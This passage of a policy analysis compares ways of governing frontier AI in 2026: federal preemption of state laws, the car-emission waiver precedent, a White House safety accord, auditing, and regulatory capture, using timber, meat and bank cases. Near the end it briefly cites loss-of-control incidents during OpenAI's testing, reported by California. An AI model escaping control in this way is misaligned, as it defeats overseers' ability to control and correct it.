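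A federal law would also limit the federal government's own powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice made the company withdraw the model for everyone. Bullock calls this an improvised licensing system without due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal bodies could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders, which companies could challenge in court.

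Federal preemption does the least harm when the federal rule that replaces state law is strict. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care against harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty and the blocking power resemble the central parts of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, so states that lost their own laws would gain much of what that bill would have provided. But the blocking power would protect people only if officials used it, and state laws would be overridden whether or not they did.

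### The car-emission precedent

In 1967 Congress faced a similar choice about car exhaust. Carmakers feared that each state would set its own limits, and California's were already stricter than the federal ones. Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers have to meet at most two standards.

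The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California each waiver unless it finds that the state was unreasonable in judging its standards, taken together, to be at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that carmakers could not comply in time. Comparing the standards as a whole lets California be looser on one pollutant if it is stricter on others. The same method could settle most disputes over whether a state's AI law is stronger.

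For decades this arrangement let one state test stricter limits before the rest of the country decided whether to follow. An AI version might let California or Massachusetts require quarterly audits and let other states copy the requirement word for word. Companies would follow two sets of rules instead of fifty.

The exception is weak because it depends on the federal government's goodwill. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2008, then granted it a year later under a new president. The Trump administration withdrew part of another waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress cancelling California's waivers for its electric car rules and stricter truck standards, and California sued. AI companies plan large training runs years ahead, so rules that change with each president could give them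 less certainty than a plain federal floor.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, while Congress debated these bills, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

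If the companies keep these promises, they will have auditors a year or more before Illinois requires them. Nvidia, best known for its chips, has made the same promise as the model developers. But no agency can fine a company for breaking the accord. At most, a state could use a broken promise as evidence that the company misled the public, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

On the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. The bill might have failed without the accord, but the accord fits a pattern Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments, where a modest step weakened demand for a strict law mainly when the whole industry took it together.

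Companies scored unevenly on their 2023 White House commitments, which is a reason to be cautious about the accord. All of the accord's six companies except SpaceX had made those commitments. The new promises are easier to check because they involve definite steps, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, whereas the 2023 pledge on model weights concerned security measures that outsiders could not see.

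It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Until those standards exist, the auditors will probably have to measure each company against its own rules.

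## Signs that a template raises the floor, and signs that it blocks stricter rules

The older cases and the AI laws passed so far suggest nine things to look for in a bill that builds on companies' own rules. The table compares eight cases on these points.

| | UK timber buying | US meat plans | Bank models | Virginia privacy | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
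| May others go further? | Yes | Not states | Yes | Yes | Other states, not cities | Other states | Other states, not cities | Hardly |
| Did a stricter rule die? | None clear | Partly | Yes, for trading | None clear | Yes, audits | Yes, release ban | None clear | Drafts softened |
| Can firms loosen their own plans? | Down to the pass mark | If still adequate | If supervisors approve | By disclosing more uses | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | If still state of the art |
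| Is there a limit firms did not set? | Yes | Yes, penalty lost in 2001 | Formula, later a floor | Some | No | No | No | Partly |
| Who picks and pays the checker? | Government | Government | Supervisors check | No routine check | None required | None required | Company | Company, AI Office reviews |
| Does an outsider judge rival rules? | Yes | Inspectors, weakly | Supervisors | No | No | No | No | AI Office |
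| Does it bind firms that never volunteered? | Only government suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Act |
| Do firms get legal protection? | No | No | No, but lower capital | Warning before any suit | No | No | No | Partial |
| Review or expiry date? | Repeated reviews | None fixed | None fixed | None fixed | Yearly advice from 2027 | Office can add duties | None known | Review dates in the Act |

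Adding up the good answers in each column would mislead. The meat rules do badly on the top row, yet Salmonella declined while they were in force. New York's law does well on that row but lost more than any other law in the table.

### Who can still change the rule

Someone has to be able to strengthen a template that turns out too weak. Connecticut and Maryland could add to Virginia's privacy framework, and Illinois could add audits to California's text, because neither original bound other states. Slaughterhouse regulation is an exception. Federal law stops states from adding their own rules, but contamination still fell after 1996, when that restriction was paired with a national Salmonella limit. The freedom to go further also does little if states don't use it. Nothing in SB 53 stopped New York from keeping its release ban, but the governor replaced the ban with California's wording.

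The most direct evidence of blocking is that a stricter rule is dropped as the template passes. New York is the strongest case because its legislature had already approved the stricter rule. But this evidence can mislead. The US Department of Agriculture dropped compulsory antimicrobial treatment from its meat proposal, and contamination still fell. Washington State held out for a stricter privacy law and still has no general privacy law.

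A provision dropped by one legislature can also return in another, so it helps to look at several legislatures over a few years. Audit requirements, which California dropped, became law in Illinois and also appear in a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included SB 1047's other controversial requirement, the ability to shut a model down completely. The template may have crowded it out, or legislators may have decided it was a poor idea. CSIS notes that the requirement went well beyond anything EU negotiators had considered for the AI Act.

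Review and expiry dates ought to matter more for AI than for timber, because AI safety methods go out of date faster. Britain has kept reviewing its approved timber labels, and California will start yearly recommendations on definitions in 2027. But the states that improved their privacy laws had no deadline for doing so, and neither did the Basel Committee, which has rewritten its capital rules several times. An expiry date is also less useful if it ends a law's duties along with its ceiling on stricter rules, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

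### What firms write for themselves

Where a law mostly requires companies to follow their own plans, a company can change its legal duties by editing its plan. It can also change them without editing the text. German banks did this when their default estimates fell after low estimates began to reduce the capital they had to hold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all loosened promises in 2025 or 2026. But the same freedom lets companies improve their plans, and all three also added something in those revisions. Meat plants chose their own control points during the years when Salmonella fell. So the freedom to revise is mainly a problem where nothing outside the plan restrains it. The EU code has such a restraint, but California's law does not.

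A limit that firms did not set is probably the most informative of the nine signs. Supreme Beef had a safety plan, but only the government's limit revealed that 47% of its samples contained Salmonella. Two large timber schemes changed their rules because of Britain's pass mark. But a low limit certifies whatever firms already do. The Icelandic fish label, for example, met a revised benchmark with a standard that was almost nine years old.

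None of the American state laws on frontier AI contains such a limit, partly because nobody has agreed on what it should be. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer decides for itself. A missing limit does more damage when the law also sets a ceiling, because other states then can't supply a limit of their own. The ceiling in meat regulation does less damage because it comes with a strict limit.

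### Who checks, and who judges the checker's standard

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. Illinois has this problem, and the pressure on auditors may not be only financial. A policy analyst interviewed for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) said that auditors are invited to the same policy and standards events as the companies they assess, which probably has some indirect influence on them.

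Public checkers are only a partial answer. German supervisors approved the models that understated risk, and USDA inspectors had left 42 of 47 meat plants with incomplete hazard analyses. Both groups were independent but lacked the expertise or data to see what was missing. The EU's AI Office is short of expertise and could miss problems in the same way.

It also matters whether anyone compares the competing private rules. AI companies' frameworks compete much as timber labels did, and no American regulator ranks them. Alaga and colleagues show how a ranking might work, with grades from A to F on seven criteria. One is credibility, meaning how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. A framework can match every current best practice and still get a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues wanted regulators to start practising early because the law might one day require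 them to make such judgements.

The rubric leaves a lot to the grader's judgement and doesn't weight the criteria. Britain's timber assessors addressed part of this problem by failing any scheme that scored zero on any criterion. Under that rule, an A for transparency could not make up for an F for credibility.

There are two serious objections to relying on an outside judge. The first is that rivalry between standards can achieve some of the same effect without one. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative's standard became more prescriptive while American governors demanded nothing of it. The second is that the judge may have interests of its own. Seafood companies and retailers provide most of the funding for the body that benchmarks fish labels. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that a central AI regulator could fall under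 the influence of AI companies, or of the many groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the best practical option for AI when ideal regulation is out of reach. Their argument depends on open processes with many kinds of participants, so it offers little support for frameworks that one company writes for itself. It fits the EU code better, and there the Commission also has some control over the result. Hennessy and Mügge say the Commission can similarly influence the technical standards that private bodies produce, both formally and informally.

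### Who has to comply, and what they get in return

A template can do little to raise the standards of the firm with the lowest ones unless the law also binds companies that would not sign a voluntary pledge. Meta refused to sign the EU code but still has duties under the AI Act, and California requires xAI to follow whatever framework it publishes.

But a company that wanted to hold the standard at its own level would also want a law that binds everyone. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law because they would avoid further compliance spending and their competitors would have to meet the same standard. Such a law would raise the floor for companies below that standard, but its backers would resist the next increase. So binding everyone distinguishes a law from a pledge, but it doesn't show whether stricter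 rules will follow.

Legal protection for firms is an easier sign to interpret. Virginia's guaranteed warning means that a company faces almost no penalty for a first violation, and the Illinois bill SB 3444 would have taken away victims' right to sue for negligence after the largest disasters. But protection can be a reasonable exchange, as it was in Bolivia, because the certificate had demanding requirements and an independent inspector had to grant it. Bolivia excused certified logging companies from state audits and ended up with more certified natural forest than any other tropical country. The EU code, which gives signatories only partial protection, is somewhere in between.

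### What shows early and what takes years

Most of these signs are in a bill's text before the vote. A reader can quickly find the preemption clause, the limits, who employs the auditor and the expiry date. Drafting records also show which stricter provisions legislators removed, and often who asked for the removal.

The outcomes take much longer to appear. It took data up to 2012 to show how German banks had responded to a 2007 rule. A court removed the penalty for exceeding the USDA's Salmonella limit five years after the agency announced the limit. In 2021, Virginia's framework seemed to block stricter privacy law, and that view became hard to defend only after Connecticut had amended its law three times, the last in 2026. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Judging by these cases, it is much too early to say that it has blocked stricter rules in California, although its effect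 on the text of New York's law is already clear.

Companies' conduct can be a sign of either effect, and it is most informative when a stricter bill appears. Public endorsement of a modest law is weak evidence. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to want to stop stricter law or just to want a workable one. Either kind of company would endorse the modest law 90% of the time, so an endorsement doesn't change the observer's estimate. A company that wants to stop stricter law opposes the next bill 80% of the time, while the other kind opposes it 40% of the time because some strict bills are badly drafted. One act of opposition raises the estimated chance that the company wants to stop stricter law from 50% to 67%, and a second,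 on a separate bill, raises it to 80%. Support for a bill that would burden the company lowers it.

On this test, OpenAI's opposition to both California bills and its letter asking Massachusetts to follow Illinois are signs of blocking, while its endorsement of the Illinois audits is evidence against it. Anthropic's efforts to soften SB 1047 are also a sign of blocking, but its support for the Massachusetts evaluations is evidence against it. Neither of these two records settles the company's motive. Amazon's record comes close, because the company stated its aim in internal documents.

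### Three paths from private rules to public ones

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), by Auld, Casovan and colleagues, applies lessons from older private standards to AI. Graeme Auld had worked on forest certification, including whether non-state rules "ratchet up" global standards. The article describes how private actors may use their own rules to fend off the state, to push it into adopting particular rules, or to show governments that a different kind of regulation is possible. It found that work on AI ethics standards at the time mostly followed the second approach, which could favour whichever standard came first.

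The company safety frameworks have mostly taken that path too, and the spread of SB 53's wording shows that the early text did gain an advantage. But the paths describe aims, and one company can pursue two at once. In August 2026, OpenAI was pushing California to strengthen its law while trying to hold Massachusetts to the Illinois level.

Auld and colleagues also predicted that the pattern would be unstable and listed three things that could upset it: rising demands for governance, events that focus attention, and local versions of the rules. All three have since happened in frontier AI. The break-in at Hugging Face drew attention only a few weeks before OpenAI's request to California, and Illinois and Massachusetts wrote local versions of the rules. Rising demands are supposed to make companies more likely to fend off the state, but so far the evidence is mixed.

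Two of the four researchers worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing its own certification programme. The four studied ethics standards, where the worst outcomes are less severe than those frontier laws address. The three paths are still a better guide than simply dividing companies into sincere and cynical ones.

Wei and colleagues use a stricter test for regulatory capture than much of the debate does. They count something as capture only if industry influence produced it and the outcome harms the public interest. Finding a company's sentences in a statute proves influence but not harm, which is harder to establish, partly because people disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. Their 17 interviews in early 2024, with experts who did not work for the developers of general AI models, produced 14 different aims for AI regulation.

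In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. One think tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's first scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and more of them feared weak laws or no laws than rules designed to keep out competitors. They gave this assessment before any of the state AI laws in the table existed, and it has held up fairly well.

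The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises research that found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events, and compares the techniques with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. This is a reason to look harder at a company's lobbying, but it is weak evidence about any particular statute, since a company can use these techniques and still fail to get the law it wants.

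### Where AI differs from timber, meat and banks

There are so few frontier developers that researchers will never have enough companies for a comparison like the German study's, which covered 45 banks that used models and more than 1,500 that did not. A handful of firms can also agree on a modest step more easily than thousands of forest owners can, and in the survey experiments, a modest step by a whole industry weakened demand for strict law the most. One advantage for regulators is that an agency could assign a competent team to every company.

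Nine-year-old rules may still work for Icelandic cod, but AI also changes faster than fisheries do. The top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework was meant to be a distant prospect, but one of the company's models reached it 16 months later. A review every few years could therefore miss several generations of models.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated, and AI has all three conditions. Lawmakers who recognize that they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the companies. Banks also employed most of the experts on their risk models, but bank regulators could eventually check those models against actual defaults.

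Nobody can yet count catastrophes caused by AI, and a few years without one prove little. Five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the yearly chance of one were 1%, and still 77% likely if it were 5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible would be only 55% confident in the lower one after those five years. Regulators therefore can't wait for results the way the USDA could with Salmonella samples.

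The nearest substitute is probably a count of near misses, such as the loss-of-control incidents during testing that California says OpenAI admitted to. SB 53 leaves out most near misses. Including them would do more than any other single amendment to make the other signs measurable.

### The federal choices in December 2026

Congress had passed none of its frontier AI proposals by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current term ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced, so these readings are partly about what a new Congress might take up.

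The June draft of the Great American AI Act looks more likely to block stricter rules than to raise the floor. Its ban on state laws is broader than the duties it imposes and would take effect before them. It would also shield auditors from lawsuits, and its limit on risk is loose. In its favour, a federal department would judge the quality of companies' frameworks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

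The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, is mixed. Its bar on state laws is narrower than the June bill's, and its emergency orders are a real limit. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, preferred its auditing provisions and narrower preemption to the June text and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The worry is that its bar on state laws has no listed expiry date and covers audits and incident reporting, two areas where states have been improving on one another's rules.

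Representative Trahan's November revision does best on these signs because Massachusetts could pass stricter rules if the federal law got something wrong, though companies would still hire their own auditors. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the federal blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The revision is also a good test of companies' conduct, since a company that wants those duties to be national can say whether it would accept them as a minimum that states could exceed.

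The Senate proposal has the strictest limit and one of the widest bars on states, so it is the hardest to judge without a text. According to Stan, the negotiators are Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who still disagree over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies tested their own models, any decision to block a release would rest on evidence they supplied. Developers could also challenge a blocked release in federal court, so Congress would need to define the power to block releases clearly. The USDA lost its Salmonella penalty because an old statute did not clearly give it the power to impose it.

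The White House accord does not legally block stricter rules, and its promise of auditors by 31 December goes beyond anything the states have yet put into effect. The political risk is that the signatories will cite it in 2027 as a reason to oppose mandatory review. The standards due on 31 January will show whether anyone outside the companies has set a limit.

If Congress passes nothing, California, New York and Illinois keep their laws and every state can still pass stricter ones. That is the best outcome on the top row of the table but a poor one on the fourth, because the only limits in the three laws are ones that companies wrote. The Massachusetts evaluations, which negotiators have until 5 January to settle, would at least let outsiders say publicly when a company has judged its own models too generously.
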